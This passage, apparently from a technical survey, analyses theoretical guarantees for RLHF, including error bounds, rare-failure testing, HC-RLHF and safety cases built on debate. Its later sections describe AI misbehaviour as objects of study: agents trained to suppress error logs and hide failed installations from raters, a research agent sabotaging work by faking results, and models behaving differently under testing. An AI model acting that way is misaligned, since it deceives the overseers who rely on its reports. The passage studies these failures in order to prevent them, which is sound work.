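These theorems are still useful to a developer. The rate shows how many more comparisons a smaller error requires, and the formula identifies quantities, such as coverage, that an ordinary accuracy test can miss. Upper bounds alone don't reliably rank methods, because one may be larger only because its proof is looser. A ranking is secure when one method's lower bound on error exceeds the other's upper bound under the same assumptions. In the earlier four-response example, this ranks pessimism ahead of maximum likelihood.

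### Averages and rare failures

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is no KL penalty, and the average gap ε is 0.01. The gap could be 0.01 on every prompt, or it could be 1, a total failure, on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest. If the gap is never negative, Markov's inequality limits the share of prompts with a gap of at least s to ε/s, so at most 2% of prompts can have a gap of 0.5 or more.

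In a restricted class, the gap on a single prompt can be negative, because the policy that is best on average may be poor on some prompts. For example, the learned policy could be 0.2 better than the comparison policy on half the prompts and 0.22 worse on the other half. The average gap would be only 0.01, even though half the prompts had a gap of 0.22. Markov's inequality would rule this out if gaps could not be negative.

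Rare failures matter more as use grows. A harm rate of 0.001 adds at most 0.001 to the average gap, but over a billion conversations it amounts to a million harms. To guarantee no more than one expected harm in a billion conversations, a developer would need ε = 10^(−9). Under the bound √(log(1/δ)/n) with δ = 0.05, that takes about 3 × 10^18 comparisons.

### When the prompts change

Let ρ(x) be the probability of a prompt in training, ρ′(x) its probability in use, and ℓ(x) a non-negative loss. If no prompt is more than w times as common in use as in training, then

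Σ ρ′(x)·ℓ(x) = Σ [ρ′(x)/ρ(x)]·ρ(x)·ℓ(x) ≤ w·Σ ρ(x)·ℓ(x) ≤ w·ε.

With ε = 0.01 and w = 10, the bound on the loss rises to 0.1. The real loss can reach this bound. If the model fails completely on 1% of training prompts, has zero loss on the rest, and those failing prompts make up 10% of real use, the average loss is 0.1. At w = 100 the bound is 1, which every policy satisfies when losses lie between 0 and 1. If a prompt in use had no chance of appearing in training, w is infinite.

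The same inequality applies to groups of users. If one group writes 2% of the training prompts, w is 50 for that group, and an overall bound of 0.01 guarantees that the group's loss is at most 0.5. There is no useful value of w for people who try to misuse a model, because they look for prompts where the model fails.

### Whether a developer can compute the bound

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a developer cannot use earlier bounds to calculate ε from the data and the trained reward model. (They are a different group from the developers of SE-POPO.) Some of these bounds depend on the complexity of the class of reward functions, which is generally unknown for a neural network. Others include a coverage coefficient that depends on the true reward and the best policy, neither of which the developer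 knows.

A third problem is the non-vanishing term, mentioned earlier, in the bound of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for nonlinear reward models. Their bound on the parameter error has the form

a·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²·n) + (λ + b₂/γ + b₁·b₂·B)·B²),

where d is the number of parameters, B limits their size, b₁ and b₂ limit the reward's first and second derivatives, λ is a regularisation constant, and a and γ are further constants. With a = γ = b₁ = B = 1, b₂ = 0.1 and λ = 0, the bound stays above 0.44 even with infinitely many comparisons.

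Chen and colleagues replace this with a bound that tends to zero. Let g_i be the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the difference in reward between the two responses in comparison i, and let

Σ = (1/n)·Σ_i g_i·g_iᵀ.

The theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue α of the matrix Σ to be positive, so that the comparisons carry information about every direction in parameter space. One version evaluates Σ at the true parameters, and another evaluates it at the learned parameters, so a developer can calculate α directly. Both versions also assume that the true reward lies in the class. In the nonlinear case, they require n to exceed an unspecified minimum and the derivatives to stay within known bounds everywhere.

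If α is zero, the bound is empty, as the researchers acknowledge. α is always zero for large reward models, because Σ is an average of n rank-one matrices. Its rank is therefore at most n, and it has a zero eigenvalue whenever there are more parameters than comparisons. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts yielded at most about 1.2 million comparisons, while a reward model with 2 billion parameters would need at least 2 billion. More data may not be enough to make α nonzero, because a constant added to all rewards cancels in every comparison. A reward model with a bias term in its output layer therefore has α = 0 for any n.

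The paper's experiment, on a simulated running robot, avoids both problems by using a reward model with only 84 parameters and no output bias. After 100 comparisons, the model ranked 73.4% of pairs correctly. Another 50 chosen at random raised this to 77.4%, while 50 chosen to increase α raised it to 96.4%. The theory was clearly useful for deciding which comparisons to collect, but not for certifying the result. Even in the simpler linear case, the formula with d = 84, n = 150 and δ = 0.05 allows a typical error of 3.7 in the reward differences, large enough that a pair people judge 97.5% to 2.5% could look like an even split.

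### Testing the finished model

A developer can also test the trained model without considering how it was trained. If the model fails on a fraction p of prompts, n independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. As Cook (2010) explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n when every test succeeds, because log 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

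| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Failures in a billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 1 million |
| 10^(−6) | about 3 million | 1,000 |
| 10^(−9) | about 3 billion | 1 |

A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. This limit applies to the underlying rate, not to the number of failures in later use. If the true rate is 0.1%, the next 3,000 conversations have a 35% chance of containing more than three failures. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) lists confusing the underlying rate with the number of later failures among the rule's incorrect extensions.

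Testing requires no assumptions about convexity, realisability or exact optimisation, but the test prompts must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the prompts in use, the developer must have a reliable way to recognise failures, and the model must behave the same whether or not it is being tested. The developer must also settle on the model before seeing the results. Choosing freely among 20 candidates after testing them all on the same prompts would require about 6,000 tests without a failure, instead of 3,000, for the same 0.1% limit, by a union bound over the candidates.

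No one can run three billion careful tests, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from smaller ones. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model produces a given harmful output, which they can often calculate from the model's token probabilities without waiting for a failure. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. If p is the level exceeded by one prompt in n, their method assumes that, for large n,

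−log(−log p) is a linear function of log n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the exponent by two thirds, so the forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability of at least about 0.002, and one in 100,000 has at least about 0.017.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest failure probability among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They can therefore be used to anticipate failures that no test has yet produced, but they carry no guarantee. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

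### HC-RLHF and its safety test

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) makes a test of the finished model part of the algorithm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. It builds on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm, and then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. HC-RLHF sets aside some prompts before training. It trains a candidate under a stricter version of the cost limit, generates responses to the m held-out prompts, and calculates

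U = (average cost) + t·s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If U is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. With m = 4,000, s = 5 and δ = 0.1, the average measured cost has to be below about −0.10.

The guarantee is that the algorithm returns a model with a true average cost above zero with probability at most δ. The proof is short:

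1. The algorithm returns an unsafe model only if the true average cost is above zero and U is at most zero.
2. The true average cost is then greater than U.
3. That happens with probability at most δ, because the held-out prompts played no part in training.

The proof holds however the candidate was produced, so it covers neural networks and imperfect optimisation, unlike most of the theorems in earlier sections. The printed algorithm omits the user's cost limit from the test, so the proof applies only when that limit is zero. Subtracting the limit from each cost extends the proof to other limits.

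Even when δ is low, most of the models an algorithm returns can be unsafe. Suppose that δ is 0.1, that training produces an unsafe candidate in 990 of 1,000 runs, and that each unsafe candidate passes the safety test with probability 0.1. On average, the algorithm then returns 99 unsafe models and at most 10 safe ones. The guarantee holds because only 9.9% of runs return an unsafe model, but over 90% of the returned models are unsafe.

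The t-test also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which can fail when harms are rare and severe. Suppose a model's responses each have a cost of −0.01, except for one in 10,000 that has a cost of 200. The true average is about +0.01, so the model is unsafe. But a sample of 4,000 responses has a 67% chance of containing none of the harmful ones, in which case the model passes. The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which avoids the normality assumption but requires a known limit on the costs and a larger margin. Chittepu and colleagues point out that neither test allows for a change in the prompts.

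HC-RLHF also does not train its cost model to make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. It uses only the Bradley–Terry loss, which does not change when every cost shifts by the same amount. If all the costs happened to be 5 points lower, the same language model could pass a test that it would otherwise fail. Safe RLHF, by contrast, adds terms to this loss that push harmful responses towards higher costs and harmless ones towards lower costs.

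Chittepu and colleagues trained three models. With the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, they ran 30 trials on resampled sets of 1,000 training examples, with δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the test, and every one was safe by the cost model's standard on a large held-out data set. Zero failures in 30 independent trials would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at 9.5%, just below the promised 10%. But the trials reused the same data, so they were not independent, and because no candidate was unsafe, they did not show whether the test would reject one.

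With LLaMA3.2-3B, they compared the two methods at five cost limits, with one trial for each. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4o mini also compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts:

| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 29% | 25% |
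| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 33% | 18% |

The advantage in helpfulness is fairly clear. If the methods were equally harmless, harmlessness splits at least as uneven as the observed ones would still occur about 6% and 10% of the time.

The guarantee covers only the average cost. A model with a cost of −1 on 999 responses out of 1,000 and 900 on the last has an average cost of about −0.1, so it counts as safe. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026), which shares two authors with HC-RLHF, tries to control the whole distribution of costs. It aims for a model whose cost at every quantile is no higher than the reference policy's, and its method can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The paper reports responses that are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and similarly helpful. However, its training constraint is weaker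 than its aim, because the constraint adds up the improvements over all quantiles and leaves out any quantile that gets worse. If the reference policy always costs 0, the model in the example improves by 1 at 99.9% of quantiles, and the constraint counts all of that improvement but leaves out the cost of 900.

### The difference between measured and true value

HC-RLHF tests a model against a learned score, which may be wrong. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, February 2026) addresses this problem for ordinary RLHF by bounding the difference between a policy's measured objective Ĵ and its true objective J.

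To measure Ĵ, a developer draws n prompts, generates K responses to each, and scores them with a reward model. The KL penalty comes from the log ratio v = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) of each response. Since a few extreme ratios can dominate the average, developers often clip v to lie between −c and c. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ (1 + 2βc)·[√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))] + e·√C + β·E[max{0, |v| − c}].

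The first part is the sampling error. The second is the reward shift error, where e is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution and C measures coverage, as in the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument. Here C also accounts for differences between the prompts people labelled and the prompts the deployed model receives. The last part is the clipping error.

The table uses β = 0.05, c = 10, δ = 0.05, n = 10,000, K = 4, e = 0.01 and C = 10. It also assumes that 2% of responses have a log ratio of 15 and that clipping leaves the rest unchanged.

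| Source of error | Size in the example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few prompts | 0.030 | More prompts |
| Too few responses | 0.015 | More prompts, or more responses to each |
| Reward shift | 0.032 | More human comparisons, especially of the current policy's responses and on prompts like those in use |
| Clipping | 0.005 | No amount of data; only a higher clipping limit |

The total is about 0.08. A hundred times as many prompts would only halve it, because the last two errors would remain. Raising the clipping limit c reduces the clipping error but increases the sampling error. The sum is smallest when the share of clipped responses is twice the expression in square brackets, or about 4.4% here, so a slightly lower limit would reduce the total.

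Tang and colleagues also work out how to divide a computing budget. If every response takes the same amount of compute, one response per prompt is best. If reading a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, their formula (8^(2/3)) gives four responses per prompt.

The bound applies to a policy chosen before the evaluation. If the policy is selected from M checkpoints using the same evaluation data, a second theorem replaces log(4/δ) with log M + log(8/δ). With 100 checkpoints, this increases the sampling error by about 50%. If the policy was trained on the evaluation prompts, the extra term measures how far training moved the distribution of parameters, and it can be huge. If each of 7 billion parameters contributed 0.001 to it, the sampling error with 10,000 prompts would exceed 37, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Evaluating on fresh prompts, as HC-RLHF does,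 avoids this term.

A small difference between measured and true value does not mean that the policy is good. The untrained reference policy has the smallest bound of all, because its C is 1 when the prompts match and its log ratios are all zero. The theorem is useful for checking whether a measured improvement is real. If the measured objective is 0.2 higher for a new policy than for an old one, and the error is at most 0.08 for each, the true objective is at least 0.04 higher.

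A developer cannot do this check from comparison data alone, because the bound contains e, the error relative to the true reward. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that e cannot normally be determined from pairwise labels, and they do not derive how quickly it falls as the number of comparisons grows.

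## What if people's judgements do not fit the assumed model?

A reward model's error has two parts. One comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as that number grows. The other arises when people's judgements depart from the model that the algorithm assumes, and collecting more comparisons does not remove it. This second part is zero in most of the guarantees in earlier sections, because they assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward lies in the class being fitted.

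### Raters who prefer longer answers

Suppose A is a short, correct answer with a true reward of 1, and B is a long answer that contains a mistake and has a true reward of 0. If raters judged only quality, A would win 73% of comparisons. But they also give B 1.5 points for its length. Their choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model with B ahead by 0.5, so B wins 62% of the time.

With n comparisons, the estimated reward difference between B and A settles at 0.5, while the true difference is −1. For large n, the average squared error is about

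1.5² + 4.3/n.

More comparisons reduce only the second term, and they make the wrong ranking more certain.

| Comparisons | Chance that most raters prefer the better answer |
|---|---|
| 9 | 22% |
| 99 | 0.6% |
| 999 | less than one in a trillion |

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β is 0.5. The policy trained on unlimited comparisons gives B 73% of the time. Its true value J is 0.21, below the reference policy's 0.5 and the best policy's 0.72, so training has made the model worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this kind of failure by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious feature that raters favour. In the paper's similar two-point example, RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looks predictive in training.

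The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly, so a goodness-of-fit test would not reveal the problem. In other cases, such as cyclic preferences, no reward fits perfectly, and the best fit can mislead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses in two groups. In comparisons between the groups, the average log-odds favour the first group, but the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits unlimited data gives that group the lower average score.

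### Small reward errors and bad policies

As the best-of-N example showed, a reward model that is almost right on average can still lead to a bad policy. Lukas Fluri and colleagues study when this happens in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). Let D be the distribution of prompts and responses on which developers train the reward model. The error of the reward model r̂ is

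E_D[|r̂(x,y) − r(x,y)|] / range(r),

where range(r) is the highest true reward minus the lowest. The regret of a policy is

Reg(π) = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J),

where J has no KL penalty. "Regret" here means the suboptimality gap of one policy, rescaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. They call D safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads only to policies with regret below L.

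Their positive result is that if D gives every prompt and response a positive probability, then D is safe for some ε greater than zero. For a single prompt with rewards from 0 to 1, we can find a suitable ε with a short argument. Let D_min be the smallest probability D gives to any response.

1. Suppose a policy that is optimal for r̂ gives a response y that is at least L worse than the best response y★.
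2. The reward model must score y at least as high as y★, so its errors on these two responses add up to at least L.
3. Each of them has probability at least D_min, so the average error is at least D_min·L.

An average error below D_min·L therefore guarantees a regret below L. For problems with many steps and a discount factor γ, Fluri and colleagues prove that D is safe if

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2)·(range(J)/range(r))·D_min·L,

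and that this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

The single-prompt argument is hard to apply because D_min can be very small. If the rarest response has probability 10^(−6) and L is 0.1, the argument requires an error below 10^(−7). An error that shrinks like 1/√n reaches this level after about 10^14 comparisons, ignoring constants. For texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, D_min is at most about 10^(−47), and the number of comparisons rises to 10^96. With a systematic bias, no number of comparisons may be enough. In the example with the long answer, the average error never falls below 0.75, while the argument requires it to be below 0.5·L.

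For a fixed ε, a reward model with average error below ε can still make a bad policy optimal. The construction starts with any policy that has regret of at least L and whose responses make up less than a share ε of D. The reward model r̂ equals the true reward everywhere except on those responses, where it equals the highest true reward. No single error exceeds range(r), so the average error is below ε. But the bad policy always earns the highest possible score, so it is optimal for r̂. (It may tie with a good policy, but safety requires every optimal policy to be good.) Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such an answer is so rare in training data that a reward model could score it highly with almost no increase in its average error.

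Collecting different data may not help. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no responses in common, every possible data distribution D is unsafe. The shares of D that fall on each policy's responses add up to at most 1, so at least one share must be ε or less. With ε = 0.01, a hundred harmful styles of answer with no overlap are enough to make every D unsafe.

Regularisation makes the construction harder but does not rule it out. In the regularised version of the theorem, the bad responses must make up at most a share ε/(1 + C) of the data, where C is a finite constant that depends on the penalty. As in the earlier example of an overrated response, a KL penalty is a weak defence. Suppose one response has true reward 0 and reference probability q, and all the others have reward 1. For the regularised policy to give the bad response 90% of the time, the reward model must score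 it above the others by

β·[log((1 − q)/q) + log 9].

| Reference probability q | Error needed on the bad response, β = 0.5 | Average error of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−2) | 4.4 | 0.044 |
| 10^(−4) | 6.7 | 0.00067 |
| 10^(−6) | 9.0 | 0.000009 |
| 10^(−12) | 15.9 | 1.6 × 10^(−11) |

As q falls, the error needed on that response grows only logarithmically, while its weight in the average shrinks in proportion to q. Fluri and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for RLHF with comparisons drawn from the reference policy. The data are unsafe if, for every prompt, some bad response has a low enough probability under the reference policy. But they also prove that, with regularised training, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, provided the data cover everything and the reference policy is not already optimal.

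These negative results concern the worst case, since one bad reward model is enough to make D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The best-of-N experiments described earlier also support interpreting the worst-case results cautiously, because heavy selection on grade-school mathematics reduced accuracy with only one of the four reward models.

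### Feedback that is unreliable on some prompts

If raters are unreliable only on certain prompts, it seems natural to find those prompts and concentrate on them. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to show how much this helps. The setting has two possible worlds, whose rewards differ only on a share α of prompts. On those prompts the labels depart from an even split by ε, so a rater chooses a given response with probability 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. On all other prompts the labels are coin flips. Let γ be the average loss from using the best policy for the wrong world. Gaikwad's lower bound is that after n queries, any algorithm loses at least

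(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ), where κ = 4ε·artanh(2ε) ≈ 8ε²,

in one of the worlds. Only a share α of the queries is informative, and each of those provides little information when ε is small. The upper bound assumes an oracle that flags the unreliable prompts. A majority vote on the flagged prompts then reduces the expected loss to η with

log(γ/η)/(2·α·ε²)

queries. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and η = 0.0001, the lower bound requires at least 16,000 queries, and the method with the oracle uses about 92,000. The two formulas depend on α and ε in the same way, apart from constants, so they do not show that the oracle reduces the number of queries.

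The oracle reduces the number of human judgements. Gaikwad's upper bound counts every prompt drawn, including those the oracle skips, but people need to judge only about 920 flagged prompts. Without the oracle, a simple majority vote over all prompts would need about 9.2 million judgements, since 99% of them would be coin flips. This comparison is not in the paper, and a better algorithm without the oracle might need fewer judgements than majority vote.

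The proof has a more serious problem in its rule for labels. As printed, raters choose the truly better response with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. But the better response also changes, say from A in the first world to B in the second. In the first, raters choose A with probability 1/2 + ε. In the second, they choose B with probability 1/2 − ε, and therefore A with probability 1/2 + ε again. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of queries can distinguish the two worlds, even with the oracle.

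The proof works if raters lean towards the better response in both worlds. Their feedback is then weak but not wrong. The lower bound on the loss falls exponentially with n, so it gives little support to the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. Under the rule as printed, the feedback is wrong in one of the worlds. If the two worlds are also mirror images, any algorithm loses at least γ/2 in one of them, however many labels it collects.

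Knowing where raters are unreliable still helps if someone else can judge those prompts properly. With α = 0.01, experts would check only one prompt in a hundred. Gaikwad similarly suggests letting the model abstain on ambiguous prompts and pass them to a person, with a penalty for doing so. The preprint is a working paper with placeholders for its experimental figures, so its bounds should carry little weight until someone corrects the label rule.

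### An error term that remains

Other theorems allow for a wrong model from the start and add a term for it. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study a learner whose class of N candidate reward functions may not contain the true one. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best candidate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret over T rounds is at most of order

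(1/β)·[d·log(N·T/δ) + T·ζ²],

where d measures how varied the candidates are. In the average gap, the first part tends to zero, but a term of order ζ²/β remains.

With β = 0.1 and ζ = 0.05, the remaining term is 0.025, ignoring constants. If d is 50, N is a million and δ is 0.05, the two parts are equal after about 600,000 rounds. Beyond that point, a more flexible reward model would lower the bound more than extra data would.

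The error is squared for the same reason as in the fast rates described earlier, but the advantage disappears when β is small. A policy that is optimal for a reward within ζ of the truth loses at most 2ζ, which is 0.1 here. At β = 0.01, the remaining term is 0.25, so the simpler 2ζ bound is better.

This guarantee is consistent with the construction of Fluri and colleagues because the two use different measures of error. A reward model that badly overrates one rare response can have a tiny average error despite its huge maximum error. To use the theorem, a developer needs a reward class that is accurate even on responses nobody has seen. The algorithm also requires ζ as an input, although Hong and colleagues describe how to try several values instead. It observes rewards directly, with noise that averages to zero, so the theorem covers an overly simple reward class but not biased raters.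 Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work and warn that KL regularisation can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies comparisons from several sources and assumes that their total deviation from an ideal rater stays within a budget ω. It proves upper and lower bounds on regret that scale with ω in the same way. A fixed budget suits raters whose errors become rarer over time, but raters who always favour longer responses by the same amount would need a budget that grows with every comparison.

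### Raters who see only part of the work

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show the user only a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that a rater sees such a partial record, forms a belief about what happened, and compares runs according to the Bradley–Terry model, using the expected reward under that belief. Let G be the true total reward of a run and G_obs the rater's expectation of G after seeing the record. If each run always produces the same record, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant. Perfect optimisation then produces the policy whose work looks best to the rater.

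In their main example, an agent tries to install software. A visible failure is worth 5 points less than not trying. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth 5 + r points less than not trying. A hidden failure leaves the same log as not trying, and a rater who sees that log believes with probability p that the agent hid a failure. The rater's expected loss is therefore p·(5 + r), so hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever

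p < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 5, the threshold is 50%. A rater who is 40% suspicious expects a loss of 4 when reading the log of a hidden failure, compared with 5 for a visible failure, even though the hidden failure's true loss is 10. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that such failures take at least one of two forms. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Let π★ be an optimal policy that does not look optimal, and π_obs a policy that looks optimal but is not.

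1. For any policy, the apparent value minus the true value is E⁺ − E⁻.
2. Compared with π★, π_obs has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so its E⁺ − E⁻ is larger.
3. Therefore π_obs has a larger E⁺, a smaller E⁻, or both.

They call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In overjustification, the agent sacrifices true reward to make a better impression. This can happen when raters are too suspicious. Suppose r = 1, the installation will probably fail, and the best choice is not to try. A rater who is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure expects a loss of 5.4 from it. The loss from a visible failure is only 5, so the agent learns to attempt the installation with full logging.

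Even if developers knew exactly what raters believed and corrected for it, some ambiguity about the reward can remain. Suppose two outcomes produce the same log and a rater considers them equally likely. The rater's choices then depend only on the average of the two rewards, so rewards of 5 and 5 lead to the same choices as 2 and 8. In small simulations with four settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in that setting. They prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

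*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a more realistic version in which raters form beliefs about a few features of the work instead of the whole history. The ambiguity disappears if those beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. A developer's model of the beliefs need not be exact, as long as it can represent everything the true one can. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of foundation models, but have not tested this.

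### Deciding where to spend effort

Defenders of this kind of theory can reply that an explicit misspecification term is useful even when it is large, because developers can compare it with the other terms and work on whichever is largest. The results above support this reply to the extent that they help developers choose what kind of work to do.

| Problem | What remains with unlimited comparisons | What could reduce it |
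|---|---|---|
| Rare responses, accurate raters | Nothing, but the number needed may be astronomical | Comparisons of responses that the trained policy gives |
| Reward class too simple | A gap of order ζ²/β | A more flexible reward model |
| Raters who favour length | A gap of about 0.5 in the example | Judgements that ignore length |
| Raters who see only a log | The policy that looks best, which may hide errors | Fuller records, or a model of raters' beliefs |

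The reply is less helpful for deciding how much work to do, because developers usually cannot calculate the terms. Fluri and colleagues show that, without regularisation, a data distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities, but the coefficients depend on the true reward. ζ is a maximum over responses that no one has checked. In the example with the long answer, the comparisons contain no sign of the bias.

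An independent check can supply some of the missing information. Judges who ignored length would choose the long answer 27% of the time, compared with 62% for ordinary raters. Thirty comparisons by these judges would be enough to estimate their rate to within about 8 percentage points and reveal the ordinary raters' bias towards length, which a million ordinary comparisons would only reinforce. The judges would still miss the hidden installation errors unless they also saw the full record of what the agent did.

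## Can such guarantees support an argument that a system is safe?

A developer who wants to show that a system is safe has to combine theorems about training, tests of the finished model and facts about where people will use it. The developer can present these in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use safety cases. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has proposed one for AI that relies heavily on a mathematical guarantee about training.

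### Guarantees that depend on enough resources

In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI defines an asymptotic guarantee as a proof that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. A typical specification requires the system to succeed in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases.

This differs from convergence without a rate because the error need not tend to zero, and ε can stay fixed at, say, 1%. Time is also only one of the resources, so a policy trained forever on biased judgements does not meet the condition, because the human data are not good enough. A theorem with an explicit number of steps or comparisons would still count as an asymptotic guarantee in the institute's sense.

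Without such a number, the developer needs separate evidence that training has gone far enough. The argument then has three steps:

1. Any policy close enough to the solution of the training problem makes errors in at most a share ε′ of cases (a theorem).
2. The trained policy is close enough to that solution (evidence from the actual training run).
3. Therefore the trained policy makes errors in at most a share ε′ of cases.

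The PL condition supports an argument of the same form, with a small gradient as the evidence.

UK AISI is looking for an approach between pure testing and full formal verification, because tests on current models may be weak evidence about more capable ones, and a complete formal proof about a neural network may be too hard to achieve. It expects to combine asymptotic guarantees with tests of a model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings, but says it is still far from being able to build a safety case this way.

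### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to build such an argument. In debate training, two models argue about whether an answer is right. A human judge, or a model that imitates one, picks the winner, which earns the reward. The hope is that people who cannot assess a very capable system's answer on their own can do so once an equally capable opponent has pointed out its flaws.

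The example is an AI agent that does research for the company that built it. Staff send a question to an offline data centre, where the agent works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and staff then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The safety case depends on four claims, and each needs a different kind of support.

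| Claim | Theorem that would support it | Does one exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | Global convergence for two neural networks trained against each other | Only for much simpler games |
| At any such equilibrium, errors make up at most a share ε′ | A proof that the best play gives correct answers | For debaters with unlimited computing power; for realistic ones, the proof was still forthcoming in May 2025 |
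| Continued training keeps the error rate below ε during use | A regret bound for online learning | For convex problems, but not for large language models |
| The setting tolerates an error rate of ε | No theorem about training can establish this | It depends on an analysis of possible harms |

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way. They use the exercise to find out which pieces are missing.

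### Reaching the equilibrium

At an approximate global equilibrium, neither debater could raise its average reward by more than a little, even by switching to a completely different policy. Buhl and colleagues divide the claim that training has reached such an equilibrium into three parts: an efficient pair of models with this property exists, training has levelled off, and it levelled off at a global equilibrium. A developer can observe diminishing returns from training, but this supports only the second part, and training can level off far from the optimum, as in the earlier two-response example.

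For the global part, Buhl and colleagues cite a result that an algorithm can compute the equilibrium of a tabular Stackelberg game in polynomial time. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, and "tabular" means that each player has a separate entry for every situation. They consider this weak evidence because the debaters are neural networks trained by gradient steps. Even in the tabular case, the existence of a fast algorithm does not imply that gradient training is fast. On the chain problems described earlier, for example, a planner that worked backwards from the rewards would quickly find the best policy, but softmax policy gradient would not. A capable model might also avoid exploring some high-reward behaviour during training, so that training levels off short of the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues say no one yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

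UK AISI remarks that learning theory establishes convergence to a near-optimum only if everything is convex. This is wrong about non-convex problems in general but close to right about the networks in this safety case. As described earlier, softmax policy gradient reaches the best policy in tabular problems, although the expected reward is not concave in the logits. Those proofs rely on a separate logit for every action in every state, so that training can change one choice without disturbing the others, but a neural network shares its parameters across all prompts. The proofs also assume one learner with a fixed reward, whereas each debater's reward depends on what the other has learned. UK AISI hopes for more from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

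### Whether the winning answers are correct

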